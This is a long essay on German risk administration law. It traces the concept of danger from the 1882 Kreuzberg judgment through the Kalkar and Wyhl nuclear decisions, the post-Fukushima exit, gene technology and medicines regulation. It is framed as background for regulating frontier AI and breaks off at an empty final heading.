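# German risk administration law and its application to frontier AI

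## Danger and risk in German police law before nuclear power

German lawyers have worked for decades on whether a state may restrict a technology before anyone can show that it is dangerous, first for nuclear reactors and later for medicines and genetically modified organisms. The result is risk administration law (Risikoverwaltungsrecht), the part of administrative law that governs state decisions about risks under incomplete knowledge. The same question arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each generation of models can do things that earlier ones could not, which leaves little experience to forecast from. Some of the harms that researchers fear would also be very large, so a state that waits for more experience may suffer serious harm first.

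German risk law starts from the concept of danger (Gefahr), which is much older than nuclear power or AI. Prussian judges turned it into a limit on state power in the nineteenth century.

### The Kreuzberg judgment

In the early modern German states, "police" had a much broader meaning than it does today. Durner's commentary *Kreuzbergerkenntnis* describes authorities who looked after the whole welfare of the population, regulating even the size of bread rolls and chaining cheating bakers to the town pillory. Liberal writers wanted to limit the police to protecting against real dangers. The Prussian General Law of 1794 seemed to support them, because one clause described the office of the police as keeping public peace, safety and order, and averting dangers that threaten the public or its individual members. But Prussian officials continued to read "public order" as "public welfare", which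 let them intervene in almost every area of life.

In 1879 the Berlin police issued an ordinance to protect the monument to the wars against Napoleon on the Kreuzberg hill. The ordinance prohibited new buildings nearby from blocking the view of the monument or the view from its foot over the city, and it left the police to settle the details for each building. The police refused a landowner permission to build a four-storey house. The owner sued, and on 14 June 1882 the Prussian Higher Administrative Court ruled in the owner's favour.

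The judges observed that the ordinance gave the police boundless discretion over other people's property, and found that the general clause could not serve as its statutory basis. "Public order" did not mean the whole common good. The history of the clause supported this reading, since its drafters had considered adding public prosperity to the list and deliberately left it out. Although a grossly ugly building might disturb public order, a slight change to a view did not. The state would have to pass a special law to impose restrictions of that kind.

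The Munich law professor Peter M. Huber, in *Risk Decisions in German Constitutional and Administrative Law*, calls the ruling the birth of modern public law in Germany, though Durner notes that the same court had decided nearly identical facts in a similar way two years before. Under the ruling, the police had no general power to interfere unless there was a danger. The legislature could go further only by passing a statute for the purpose, and Durner traces planning law and the law on historic monuments to that requirement. Later rulings of the court refined the concept of danger and influenced the Prussian police act of 1931, and the police laws of the German states still contain a modernised version of the clause.

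### Danger as a forecast

A danger is a situation that is sufficiently likely to harm a legally protected interest if nobody intervenes. Protected interests include life, health, property, the legal order itself and the working of state institutions. *Risiko* (Eichberger, Funke and colleagues, 2026) adds that the authority must judge the situation as an objective observer would at the moment of decision, without hindsight. An officer who has looked into the facts properly and reasonably expects harm therefore acts lawfully even if no harm was coming. Acting on a threat imagined out of tiredness or fright is unlawful.

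Whether there is a danger therefore depends on a forecast. Marburger, in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, explains that in ordinary police cases the forecast rests on general life experience, because everyone knows roughly what happens when a drunk driver sets off or a child runs into the road. Ibler (2013), in *Gefahrenverdacht und polizeiliche Generalklausel*, adds specialist knowledge and the rules of logic, and stresses that administrative courts may review the forecast in full. The police need not be certain that harm will occur, but a bare possibility is normally not enough, and a hypothesis or speculation is certainly not enough.

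The probability of harm an authority needs before it can act lies somewhere between bare possibility and certainty. The higher the rank of the threatened interest and the greater the potential harm, the lower the required probability. German lawyers call this the Je-desto-Formel ("the more, the less" formula).

An invented example shows how far the required probability can fall as the possible damage grows. Loose tiles hang over a yard. In the first version, they could hit only a window that would cost 300 euros to replace, and the authority would close the yard only if the probability of the window breaking were at least 0.5. Engineers measure risk as probability times damage, and by that measure the authority acts at an expected loss of 0.5 × 300 = 150 euros. In the second version, people walk through the yard and a tile could kill one of them. If the loss of a life is set at 3 million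 euros, purely for the calculation, the expected loss reaches 150 euros at a probability of 150 ÷ 3,000,000, or 1 in 20,000.

German courts weigh probability against harm without calculating like this. They put no price on a life and have no fixed figure at which a danger begins. Under the calculation, the necessary probability shrinks towards zero as the potential damage grows, so every imaginable catastrophe would eventually count as a danger and the concept would no longer limit anyone. The rule that a bare possibility is not enough sets a minimum probability, but not a firm one. In 1981, Marburger accepted that even a remote possibility can be enough in exceptional cases when the potential harm is great.

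### Suspected danger

Often an authority sees signs of danger but does not yet have the facts for a forecast. This is called a suspected danger (Gefahrenverdacht), and an anonymous bomb threat is a typical case. Ibler distinguishes two sources of doubt. The present facts may be unclear, or they may be clear enough but nobody knows what they will lead to, because experience or knowledge about causes is lacking. Some writers would use the term only when the facts are unclear.

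Most courts and scholars let the authority act on a suspicion of danger, since it would otherwise have to wait until damage occurred, but they restrict what it may do. It may investigate, for instance by drilling test holes in soil that could be contaminated, and secure the site in the meantime. It normally may not treat the suspicion as proven and permanently remove the supposed danger.

On Huber's account, a measure can count as investigating a suspected danger, rather than removing it, and still be as final for the owner as a ban. In one case Huber reports, the authorities suspected that calves had received hormones in their feed. The feeding later proved to have been lawful, but the Federal Court of Justice still held the slaughter of the animals lawful because there had been no other way to clear the matter up.

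In 2012 the higher administrative court in Mannheim rejected even this, holding that the general police clause does not cover a mere suspicion and that any interference with rights at that stage needs a special statute. Ibler agrees, arguing that the law requires harm to be sufficiently probable, and that a mere possibility that it is sufficiently probable is not enough. Stretching the clause by analogy would, on this view, give the police a power that parliament never granted. Ibler argues that the police could still react to serious new threats, because the sliding scale treats even a modest probability of harm as a danger where lives are at stake. For less serious threats, legislatures have long written special powers, such as the rule in the Federal Soil Protection Act that lets an authority order tests on land under concrete suspicion.

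That reply is convincing for bomb threats. It is weaker where nobody can say whether the probability is modest, tiny or nil.

### When experience is missing

A suspicion of danger is useful to an authority because inquiry can settle it, for example by testing a soil sample. Huber describes cases in which scientists cannot tell whether something is harmful and will not be able to find out within a reasonable time, such as some involving medicines, food preservatives and exposure to certain kinds of radiation. The authority then has no experience on which to base a forecast of harm. Without a forecast there is no danger in the legal sense, so the general police clause gives the authority no power to intervene.

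A much later case shows the same gap, though it involved no advanced technology. *Rechtmäßigkeit der Kampfundeverordnung* (2002), an opinion by the research service of the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, records that on 3 July 2002 the Federal Administrative Court struck down essential parts of Lower Saxony's ordinance on keeping dangerous animals. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, later summarised the reasoning. On the scientific knowledge of the time, nobody could infer from a dog's breed that the dog was dangerous. Restrictions based on breed alone were therefore precautions rather than measures to avert a danger, and the government could not impose them by ordinance under its general police powers. Parliament had to decide the matter in a special act. As in the Kreuzberg case 120 years earlier, the state may have been free to act, but not on the legal basis it had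 used.

The concept of danger is also hard to apply to technology. Heun, in *Staatliche Risikosteuerung und Verfassung*, gives the example of nuclear power stations, where an accident is extremely unlikely but would be catastrophic. A regulator who waited until harm was sufficiently probable would act too late, and Huber remarks that nobody would have accepted supervision that began only then. General life experience is also of little use in predicting reactor accidents. Marburger notes that the forecast in technical matters has to come from experts.

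Lawyers responded by adding levels below danger. A risk (Risiko) is a possible harm that falls below the danger threshold, either because it is too unlikely or because too little is known to forecast it. State measures against such harms are called risk precaution (Risikovorsorge). Residual risk (Restrisiko) is the level below risk, the possibility of harm that everyone has to bear. Nuclear law and the Constitutional Court's Kalkar decision of 1978 set its exact boundary.

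The state must in principle avert a danger, should reduce a risk as far as it reasonably can, and may leave a residual risk alone. Eichberger and colleagues illustrate the scheme with road traffic. The police may stop a drunk driver on the spot. The risk that cars in general pose justifies safety standards for their construction. Society accepts the chance of an accident that remains after all precautions. (A rival school holds that danger and risk differ in kind and not only in degree.) For regulating a new technology, the boundary between risk and residual risk matters more than the one between danger and risk, because the state may restrict freedom as a precaution only when a risk exceeds the residual level.

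### From permission to duty

Basic rights had traditionally worked as defences against the state. In its first abortion judgment, in 1975, the Constitutional Court held that the right to life and human dignity also oblige the state to protect life against other private persons. This constitutional duty to protect (Schutzpflicht) also covers other basic rights. The court later applied it in cases concerning hostages of terrorists, people living near nuclear plants, and aircraft noise. According to Huber, legal scholars extended the duty from dangers to risks.

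According to Eichberger and colleagues, citizens can enforce the state's duty to protect in court only where a high-ranking interest such as health is at stake and the state has done nothing or something obviously inadequate. *Fundamental Rights Protection in Germany* (Calliess 2021) describes a somewhat stricter test, occasionally used by the Constitutional Court, that requires protection to be effective and based on a careful investigation of the facts. Even under this test, the legislature has wide discretion over how to provide that protection.

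Marburger went further and concluded from the duty that the state must not admit novel technologies until their risks are sufficiently controllable. This was a scholar's inference, not a court holding. It concerned physical harm from technical systems, and Marburger expressly left out the threat to privacy from electronic data processing and the possible dangers of molecular genetics research.

Keeping a technology out until someone has shown that it is controllable requires a particular legal instrument, which reverses the ordinary burden of justification. A citizen who acts within the limits of a basic right does not have to justify their actions. Calliess explains that the state must justify every interference, which needs a statutory basis and must be suitable, necessary and fairly balanced. The Constitutional Court's pharmacy judgment of 1958 shows how strict these requirements can be.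 Bavaria had limited the number of pharmacies to keep the existing ones profitable. The court saw no danger to public health from additional pharmacies and annulled the law.

A licensing requirement reverses this by forbidding an activity until an authority has checked and permitted it, so the applicant has to show that the legal conditions are met. Under the Atomic Energy Act, for example, an authority may license a plant only if the operator has taken the precautions that the state of science and technology requires. The change matters most when nobody knows whether an activity is dangerous. The authority then cannot make the forecast it needs to intervene under the police clause, but it can keep a plant from opening by refusing a licence.

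Huber insists that the state must still justify a licensing statute, as it must any other interference with the freedom of entrepreneurs and researchers. Parliament has to justify the scheme as a whole, and each applicant then has to make the case for a particular project. The applicant's burden depends on what the statute requires them to prove. Eichberger and colleagues point out that innovation and investment are harder under a rule that demands proof of harmlessness than under one that demands proof of harmfulness.

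## Nuclear power and the Kalkar decision, 1959 to 2021

The Atomic Energy Act of 23 December 1959 forbids anyone to build or run a reactor without a licence, and section 7(2) lists what an applicant has to show. The people in charge must be reliable and competent, and the operator needs liability cover, protection against sabotage and a site that no overriding public interest rules out. Most of the litigation has been about section 7(2) number 3, under which the applicant must have taken the precautions against damage that the state of science and technology requires.

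Even an applicant who meets every condition has no right to a licence, whereas under most German licensing statutes the authority must grant permission once the legal conditions are met. The government's draft did not include this discretion to refuse. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, asked for it because the field was new to lawmakers. The Constitutional Court later accepted it as an exception for a technology whose hazards were new in kind and degree, and saw it as a reserve power for special circumstances that nobody had anticipated.

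### The reactor at Kalkar

On 18 December 1972 two ministries of North Rhine-Westphalia granted the first partial permit for the SNR-300, a prototype fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. A fast breeder runs on a mixture of uranium and plutonium and converts the uranium around its core into more plutonium. Supporters hoped breeders would provide an energy supply barely limited by the scarcity of natural uranium.

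A farmer who lived a kilometre from the site sued, lost in the first instance and appealed. The farmer argued that an accident could cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer, and that a "plutonium economy" would force the state to watch its citizens closely to keep plutonium away from terrorists. The higher administrative court also took the second fear seriously. In August 1977 it suspended the case and asked the Constitutional Court whether section 7 was constitutional insofar as it allowed breeder reactors, because it thought parliament should have settled the matter in more concrete terms.

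On 8 August 1978 the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld the section. An abridged English translation, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), omits the passage on practical reason, which is included in a complete Chinese translation, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *【快滋生反應器核電廠案】判決* (1978).

The builders finished the Kalkar reactor in the mid-1980s, but it never went into operation. Its backers abandoned the project in 1991, and the site is now an amusement park.

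### Who decides

The lower court had relied on the essentiality doctrine (Wesentlichkeitstheorie), under which parliament must itself make the decisions that matter most for basic rights. The Constitutional Court applied the same doctrine and found that parliament had met this requirement. Whether to allow nuclear power at all is an essential decision because it deeply affects citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. Parliament made that decision in 1959. It had breeder reactors in mind, since the Act lists plutonium-239 as a nuclear fuel and the official explanation of the bill mentions reactors that produce it.

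The doctrine has limits. The constitution assigns some important political decisions to other bodies, and the court held that the principle of parliamentary democracy does not give parliament a general priority that overrides this allocation. (The English abridgement wrongly states that the court affirmed such a priority.) Parliament also did not have to state in the Act that it accepted whatever consequences breeder reactors might have. The judges compared the Act to road traffic law, which is not unconstitutional merely because it lacks a clause accepting the risks of traffic.

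The Bundesverfassungsgericht thought that taking evidence would hardly help it determine whether breeder reactors would lead to a surveillance state, because the answer depended on political developments far in the future. It held that parliament and government bear the responsibility in a situation of unavoidable uncertainty, and that courts should not substitute their own judgment because they have no legal criteria on which to base it. The executive assesses the risk of each plant.

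However, Parliament cannot treat its decision as final. If developments it could not foresee undermine the basis of the decision, the constitution may oblige it to reconsider. All state bodies must also make every effort to recognise possible dangers early. In 1978 the judges saw no need for a new law. Kalkar was a single prototype, and its annual spent fuel would contain about as much plutonium as that of two large conventional reactors. Nobody planned to decide on commercial breeders before the 1990s.

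### How precise the law must be

Section 7(2) no. 3 specifies no figures or devices. The lower court found this too vague, so the Constitutional Court compared three ways a statute can refer to technical knowledge.

The least demanding standard is the "generally recognised rules of technology", which the Machine Protection Act of 1968 used. Authorities and courts only have to find out what most practitioners think, but the law then always lags behind new developments. The "state of technology", used in the Federal Immission Control Act on air pollution and noise, sets the requirement at the forefront of technical progress, so a method can be required before it is generally recognised. Officials have to engage with engineers' disputes to decide what is necessary and feasible. The strictest standard, the "state of science and technology" in the Atomic Energy Act, requires the operator to take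 the precautions that are necessary according to the newest scientific knowledge. If engineers cannot yet build them, the authority must refuse the licence.

Suppose that most plants inspect their welds by X-ray, that a few use a better ultrasonic method, and that new research points to a kind of crack which neither method can find. Under the first standard X-rays are enough. The second requires ultrasound. Under the third, the operator has to guard against the hidden cracks as well, and if nobody knows how, the plant stays closed. (The example is invented, and it assumes that the new research is sound enough for the authority to regard the precaution as necessary.)

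The open wording serves what the court called the dynamic protection of fundamental rights. The level of protection rises with knowledge, without parliament having to amend the Act each time. The court said that fixing current safety measures in rigid statutory rules would be "regression at the expense of safety". The risk of a plant depends on the strength of its materials, the reliability of its safety systems, calculation methods and staff behaviour, and much of this changes constantly. The judges thought the executive was better equipped than parliament to keep up with these changes.

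This leaves citizens and operators with less legal certainty and passes the hard questions from parliament to authorities and courts. The judges accepted these drawbacks, at least where parliament would otherwise have to pass unworkable rules or none at all. They also expected the uncertainty to shrink as ordinances, administrative practice and judgments filled in the details.

### How much risk is allowed

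The court read the Act as tolerating residual risk but not residual damage. The authority must refuse a licence if building or running the plant would cause harm that violates basic rights. It may grant the licence if future harm merely cannot be ruled out with complete certainty.

The acceptable probability of harm must be as low as possible, and the graver the harm, the lower it must be. This rule extends the sliding scale of police law to possibilities of harm far below the threshold of danger. Because that scale has no firm lower end, the court needed a cutoff.

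The Bundesverfassungsgericht took its standard from practical reason (praktische Vernunft), a formula of the legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer. An authority may license a plant only if, by the state of science and technology, damage to life, health and property is practically excluded. Lawmakers estimate future accidents largely from the frequency of past ones, and where experience is too thin they must rely on simulations. All such knowledge is approximate, and new experience can correct it. The court held that demanding rules that exclude every threat to basic rights with absolute certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any licensing of technology. Uncertainties beyond the threshold of practical reason are inescapable, and all citizens must bear them as a socially reasonable burden.

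The court applied the standard again in 2010, when a complainant feared that experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could destroy the Earth. *A Farewell to Residual Risk* (Kersten 2012) quotes the judges' requirement that science must be able to rule out a disaster "of apocalyptic magnitude" completely. The complaint failed because general distrust of established physics was not enough. However large the feared harm, the complainant still had to explain coherently how it might come about. For harms of this size, the standard therefore demands a great deal of safety, but only where someone can connect the catastrophe to the activity by a plausible chain of causes.

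### Wyhl: unknown harms and narrow review

The Kalkar decision expressly left open how closely courts should check the authority's assessment, and it barely addressed harms on which science has no answer. The Federal Administrative Court addressed both points on 19 December 1985, in a judgment on the first partial permit for a nuclear plant at Wyhl on the upper Rhine. Opponents had occupied the building site for nine months in 1975 (Winter 2012, *Aufstieg und Fall der Kernenergie in Deutschland*).

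The judges held that precaution against unknown harms begins before there is a danger in the sense of police law. The authority must also consider harms that remain possible only because scientists cannot yet confirm or rule out the causal links. The judges called this a "potential for concern" (Besorgnispotential). Engineering experience is not enough in such cases, so the authority must also consider theoretical arguments and calculations, and make cautious assumptions where there are gaps in knowledge.

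This fills much of the gap that police law had left, because ignorance about causes can now stand in the way of a licence.

In Wyhl, the court made the executive responsible for identifying and assessing risks. Judges reviewing an authority's decision examine whether it gathered sufficient information, took the range of serious scientific opinion into account and avoided arbitrary conclusions, but they do not decide for themselves which experts are right. Rülle-Hengesbach's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a lawyer's pleading against the Biblis nuclear plant, quotes a letter of February 2008 in which a court still relied on Wyhl for the scope of review.

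Together, the two holdings give the licensing authority a great deal of power. It may refuse a licence on grounds that science has not established, or grant one that neighbours consider reckless, and in either case a court will look mainly at how the authority reached its view.

### Does practical reason measure anything?

The court's own president, Ernst Benda, raised some of the sharpest doubts about the formula. In a lecture printed in *Technische Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek and colleagues, 1981), he conceded that practical reason draws no sure line between precaution and residual risk, because applying it involves a value judgment. He also thought that the Kalkar decision had done little to clarify the terminology, and probably had not been meant to. Marburger complained in the same year that writers on nuclear law could not even agree whether to say "residual risk" or "remainder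 of risk".

According to Benda, the law professor Rudolf Lukes objected from the operators' side that the courts had reduced "science and technology" to science alone and equated science with everything humans know. Since knowledge is always incomplete, somebody can always ask for one more safeguard, even if it is very expensive or impossible to build. Practical reason is supposed to prevent this, but Kalkar does not indicate whether costs may be considered.

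Breuer and Marburger proposed that operators must avert dangers whatever the cost, while precautions against lesser risks depend on what is technically possible and economically reasonable. Benda found this at least constitutionally defensible, provided that cost does not decide whether science considers a precaution necessary. The proposal is hard to reconcile with Kalkar, where the judges said that present technology does not limit the precautions an operator must take.

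The law does give figures for one type of risk, radiation exposure in normal operation. The Radiation Protection Ordinance limited the dose that people near a plant could receive to 30 millirem a year, and in December 1980 the Federal Administrative Court treated the dose limits as the line beyond which residual radiation risk begins. Nobody can measure the likelihood of a core meltdown the way an inspector can measure a dose. For such accidents, "practically excluded" describes a conclusion that competent people have reached after looking at the evidence, so the formula is a weak measure. It still has some use, because an authority has to explain on the basis of current science why it regards an accident as excluded, and new findings can invalidate that explanation.

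### Who chose the burden?

Somebody has to decide that everybody must bear the residual risk, and the farmer at Kalkar argued that nobody with the authority to decide this had done so. The Act did not specify how probable or grave an accident had to be before more precautions became necessary, so officials were weighing electricity production against the lives of the population. The farmer also argued that if a country can produce the same goods more safely, parliament must ensure that producers do so.

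The court answered that parliament had chosen nuclear power in 1959 and remained politically accountable for that choice. This is a good answer to who permitted nuclear power. It is weaker on how much risk is acceptable, which the Act leaves to the executive, and weaker still for people who cannot vote. Benda cites the legal scholar Hasso Hofmann, who argued in the context of final nuclear waste storage that the state may not expose later generations to greater threats than the constitution would allow it to impose on the living.

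Another reply relies on procedure. In a 1979 decision on the Mülheim-Kärlich plant, the Constitutional Court held that the state shares responsibility for the hazards of plants it licenses, and that an authority can violate neighbours' basic rights by ignoring procedural rules meant to protect them. Neighbours have no veto, but they can insist that the authority follow those rules.

Benda wanted to extend this idea to the expert committees whose guidelines in practice determine much of what counts as the state of technology. He thought they should include minority scientific opinions, though they need not mirror society. He also argued that parliament must regulate the committees' composition and procedures before courts limit themselves to asking whether a risk assessment is tenable. Benda considered this political task urgent, but four years later the Federal Administrative Court narrowed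 judicial review anyway.

### What Fukushima changed

The reactor disaster at Fukushima in March 2011 put the duty to re-examine to the test. Germany had already agreed on a nuclear exit in 2002, and in 2010 parliament had allowed the plants to produce additional electricity. After the accident it reversed course by 513 votes to 79. The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act closed eight plants on 6 August 2011 and set dates for the rest, the last of them 31 December 2022. (An energy crisis later kept the final three running until April 2023.)

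An ethics commission appointed by the government acknowledged that the Japanese earthquake had not changed the risks of German reactors, only how people perceived them. It gave three reasons for reassessing those risks: the accident had happened in a technologically advanced country, no end was in sight even weeks later, and it began with events that the plant's designers had not prepared for. The third bears directly on practical reason, since engineers can declare an accident practically excluded only within the assumptions they started from. Meanwhile, the Reactor Safety Commission attested that German plants were robust.

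Kersten considers the amendment constitutional. Parliament may reassess a known risk even if no new risk has emerged, because the Kalkar doctrine requires it to learn from experience. It may also weigh the risk of accidents against secure supply, energy prices and the climate, and so accept nuclear power for another decade while declaring it unacceptable in the long run.

Kersten's criticism is political. The official reasons for the amendment included a promise of "absolute priority" for nuclear safety, which makes sense only if reactors keep running and can still fail. In Kersten's view, this phrase removed the residual risk from the language of the debate, and so from politics, while the risk itself remained. Kersten attributes the slow exit to the state having identified with nuclear power for almost fifty years, and follows the constitutional lawyer Ernst Forsthoff in arguing that a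 state can regulate a technology well only if it keeps its distance from it.

The criticism applies to more than the amendment. "Practically excluded" can easily become "excluded" in public speech, and voters who hear only "excluded" cannot hold parliament to account for the risk it accepted on their behalf. That undermines the court's own position that the choice was parliament's.

### The exit judgment and the climate order

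The energy companies fought the amendment in court. Adamski (2017), in *Atomausstieg*, discusses whether the exit was an expropriation and whether the companies could demand compensation. The Bundesverfassungsgericht, in its *Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 6. Dezember 2016* (2016), found the amendment largely compatible with the constitution. It held that parliament could cite Fukushima as its reason for a faster exit even without new findings about the hazards of German plants, much as Kersten had argued four years earlier.

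The companies won on narrower points. The amendment left some of them unable to use up production quotas they had received in 2002, and it devalued investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension. Parliament had to provide some form of settlement for those losses. A state may therefore stop accepting a risk it once licensed, but it may have to pay where it encouraged people to rely on the earlier decision.

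The court's order of 24 March 2021 on the Federal Climate Protection Act returned to the division of labour between parliament and the executive. The Act set annual emission limits only up to 2030 and required the federal government to set later limits by ordinance. The court found this insufficient because the limits determine how much freedom people will have in every activity that still causes emissions. It required parliament either to set the amounts itself or to give the government much more detailed criteria for setting them.

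In Kalkar the judges had tolerated open statutory terms because safety knowledge changes faster than parliament can legislate. Distributing a limited amount of emissions over the years is a different kind of decision. New findings may change the total, but how much of it each generation may use is a question of fairness, on which the government's experts have no special authority.

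## Gene technology, medicines and a general theory of risk decisions, 1989 to 2010

Parliament had chosen nuclear power long before the courts had to judge it, but gene technology reached the courts before parliament had legislated on it. The chemical company Hoechst wanted to make human insulin in Frankfurt with genetically modified bacteria, and the authorities had approved the plant under the Federal Immission Control Act, the general statute on industrial plants. Neighbours went to court, and on 6 November 1989 the higher administrative court in Kassel stopped the project in interim proceedings. It held that nobody may build or run a gene-technology plant until parliament has expressly allowed such plants by statute.

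### The Kassel order

The judges began with the constitutional duty to protect life and health. They thought gene technology could threaten both in ways nobody could yet foresee. They then relied on Kalkar, where the Constitutional Court had treated the choice for or against nuclear power as one that parliament must make. They considered the choice about gene technology similarly important, and thought parliament had not made it by passing a general statute on factories. The plant was therefore unlawful until parliament made that choice.

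Critics replied that the order turned freedom into something that needs permission. The essentiality doctrine exists to stop the executive from restricting citizens without parliament's approval, but the Kassel judges used it to restrict a company because parliament had not acted. In the Kreuzberg case the police had needed a statute to stop a house from being built, whereas now a company needed one to open a factory. Applied generally, this reasoning would forbid every new technology with serious unknown risks until parliament acted.

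The objection is stronger against the court's remedy than against its premise that parliament must regulate such a technology. The duty to protect may well require parliament to do so, but it does not follow that a court may impose a ban in the meantime. Without the order, however, the neighbours would have borne the risk created by parliament's delay.

A bill was already under way, and the Genetic Engineering Act ended the practical problem when it came into force on 1 July 1990, less than eight months after the order.

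### The Genetic Engineering Act

The Act sorts work with modified organisms into four safety levels. Level 1 is for work that, according to the state of science, poses no risk to health or the environment. Level 2 is for low risk, level 3 for moderate risk, and level 4 for high risk or the well-founded suspicion of it. The duties increase with the level. Under the original Act, a level 1 research laboratory only had to notify the authority, while riskier work needed a licence and stricter containment.

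The Central Commission for Biological Safety, a commission of outside members, advises on the classification. In 1990 it had ten scientific and technical experts and five members from trade unions, occupational safety, business, environmental protection and research funding. An authority that departs from the commission's opinion must give reasons. The authority nevertheless keeps the final responsibility, as Scherzberg points out in *Risikosteuerung durch Verwaltungsrecht*.

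Researchers test genetically modified organisms in a closed facility and then in limited field trials before seeking permission to sell a product. Each step depends on the results of the previous one, so people can gain experience while they can still contain a mistake. Before a release, the authority assesses whether there is scientific reason to expect harm that would be unacceptable in relation to the purpose of the release. Scherzberg contrasts this with chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, whose effects became clear only after forty years of use.

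The Act went further than nuclear law by protecting against *possible* dangers. Oliver Lepsius, who spoke after Scherzberg at the same meeting of German public-law scholars, observes that most lawyers rank this aim above the Act's other aim of promoting gene technology. He also reports that the constitutional lawyer Rupert Scholz objected to the Act's treatment of Level 1, which is by definition free of risk but still counts as a safety level with duties attached. Scholz thought the constitution could hardly justify stretching prevention this far.

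### Medicines as the model case

Medicines law had worked with suspicion, expert commissions and revisable licences for more than a decade when *Risikoentscheidungen im Rechtsstaat* (Di Fabio 1994) made it the model case for a general theory of state decisions about risk. Di Fabio, who later became a judge of the Constitutional Court, expected both the continuities and the breaks to be clearer in medicines law, because protecting people from harmful products is an old task of the state and closer to police work than most environmental law is. The state had also controlled almost the whole German medicines market, worth about 30 billion marks a year, since 1978.

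Di Fabio holds that averting a danger and deciding about a risk differ in kind. An authority deciding about a risk often lacks the experience on which police forecasts rest, so it works with theoretical models, statistics and comparisons instead. It also has to choose which risks to examine, what to compare them with, and how much money and freedom a reduction in risk is worth. The answers change with scientific opinion and with what society will accept.

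This strains the principle that parliament settles the essentials. Parliament often lays down little more than a purpose and a general wish for safety. Di Fabio observes that the executive then supplies the missing rules in ordinances and guidelines, which sometimes seems to reverse the principle. Scherzberg, citing Di Fabio, concludes that statutes here can no longer define narrow powers in advance, so they should instead secure the quality of decisions through rules on content, procedure and organisation.

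Outside experts gain influence for the same reason. According to Di Fabio, officials sometimes decide only formally while experts make the actual decision, and the legislature has often wanted it that way. Scherzberg gives two reasons to be cautious about this influence. Scientifically defensible estimates of how strongly a substance causes cancer differ on average by a factor of 100. Surveys of American and Canadian toxicologists also found that their judgments varied with their world view, their sex, and whether they approached a problem from the perspective of industry, government or science.

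Di Fabio's book also deals with the burden of proof. Scherzberg cites the book for the view that the choice between requiring a licence in advance and letting the authority intervene later matters less than lawyers had assumed. The low threshold helps to explain this. If a well-founded suspicion is enough for either a refusal or a recall, the authority has to substantiate the suspicion in both cases and the company has to dispel it.

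Di Fabio wanted to keep the older law. The book's central question is whether administrative law can still bind the state to legal rules once the state must manage risks.

### A medicine under suspicion

Clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, was an early test case. A World Health Organization trial published in 1978 had found fewer heart attacks but more deaths overall among the men who took it. In January 1979 the administrative court in Berlin had to decide how much suspicion the Medicines Act requires before the state may act against a drug.

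The Act requires a well-founded suspicion that a medicine, used as intended, has harmful effects beyond what medical science considers acceptable. According to Köck (2003), in *Risikoverwaltung und Risikoverwaltungsrecht*, the court read this to require some serious findings suggesting that the side effects are unacceptable. Scientists need not have confirmed the suspicion or even share it. In 1987 the higher court in Berlin accepted a danger with only a theoretical basis. Köck adds that the theory must still rest on some actual evidence, and that trivial side effects do not count.

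The authority must weigh the suspected harm against the drug's benefit. It can accept graver suspected harm the more serious the illness is, the more certain the drug's effect and the fewer the alternatives. A patient with a dangerous disorder and no other treatment might reasonably take a drug that nobody should prescribe for a mild complaint. Because the comparison includes rival medicines, a drug can fail the test when a better one comes onto the market, even if there is no new evidence against it.

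Köck leaves this decision to the authority rather than its scientific advisers, because expertise cannot settle the matter when knowledge is uncertain and the body with political legitimacy has to answer for the choice. The authority must give reasons if it rejects its commission's advice. Köck reports that German administrative courts nevertheless reviewed the weighing of risk and benefit in full, unlike the risk assessment in Wyhl, and that Di Fabio criticised them for it. Di Fabio's criticism fits the theory, since a judge who repeats the weighing also has to choose how much risk is worth taking. But full review gives much stronger protection to a manufacturer whose product may be taken off the market because of an unproven suspicion.

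A drug's licence is provisional. Clinical trials involve few people, who may react differently from ordinary patients, so many side effects come to light only after the drug is on sale. Doctors and manufacturers report them, and the authority can add conditions, suspend the licence or withdraw it. When Köck wrote, every licence also expired after a fixed period, and the manufacturer had to apply for renewal. The European Commission wanted to abolish the expiry date and strengthen monitoring instead. Köck doubted that monitoring alone would overcome inertia, because an expiry date forces the company and the authority to review the drug even when no scandal has occurred. The 2004 reform kept one renewal after five years, after which the licence normally no longer expired.

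Caution in approving medicines can also lead to deaths. A needed medicine may arrive too late, or companies may stop developing drugs for some diseases because approval costs too much. Köck accepts this, but instead of lowering the general standard would make exceptions for patients who have no other treatment and speed up procedures for important drugs.

### Learning without experience

Karl-Heinz Ladeur, a legal theorist who worked on environmental law, started from the same loss of experience but drew a more radical conclusion. According to Scherzberg, Ladeur showed that the old concept of danger relied on common experience, which both allowed the police to act under uncertainty and limited how far they could go. There is no such common experience with complex technologies, so Ladeur wanted the law to organise how knowledge is produced. He thought authorities and companies should build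 models, test them, and revise both the models and the rules.

A regulator should therefore consider what it can learn from a decision as well as what harm the decision will prevent. Scherzberg takes from Ladeur the idea that an authority should compare the burdens and effects of reducing a risk, excluding it, or permitting it under conditions that allow controlled learning. A ban may prevent harm, but it may also prevent anyone from finding out whether the activity is harmful.

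Ladeur and Di Fabio agree that the state has to regulate risks before it has experience with them, and that its decisions will be provisional. But Di Fabio wants to fit risk decisions into the established forms of administrative law, such as the formal administrative decision, the ordinance and the contract, because these forms bind the state and protect the citizen. Ladeur gives priority to keeping options open and to the whole system's ability to correct itself. Di Fabio's approach is more useful to a company that wants to know its rights today, while a regulator who expects today's classification to be wrong in five years would get more from Ladeur's.

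Scherzberg builds on Ladeur and argues that the law should allow for regulators' mistakes. Regulators may misjudge a risk, or replace a known hazard with an unknown one. Scherzberg's examples of such replacements are chlorofluorocarbons, asbestos and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs. Where the probabilities are unknown, Scherzberg recommends the method that the Constitutional Court uses for interim orders. The court compares the consequences of refusing an order if the complaint later succeeds with the consequences of granting it if the complaint later fails. For a medicine suspected of causing harm, the authority would compare the deaths from leaving a harmful drug on the market with the deaths from withdrawing a good one. Acting early makes most sense where later countermeasures would probably fail.

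This also changes the meaning of residual risk. In Kalkar it lay beyond the threshold of practical reason, whereas for Scherzberg it begins where the risks of further regulation outweigh the risks that regulation would remove. This standard is easier to explain than "practically excluded", but it requires comparing two sets of risks that may both be unknown.

### Two levels or three

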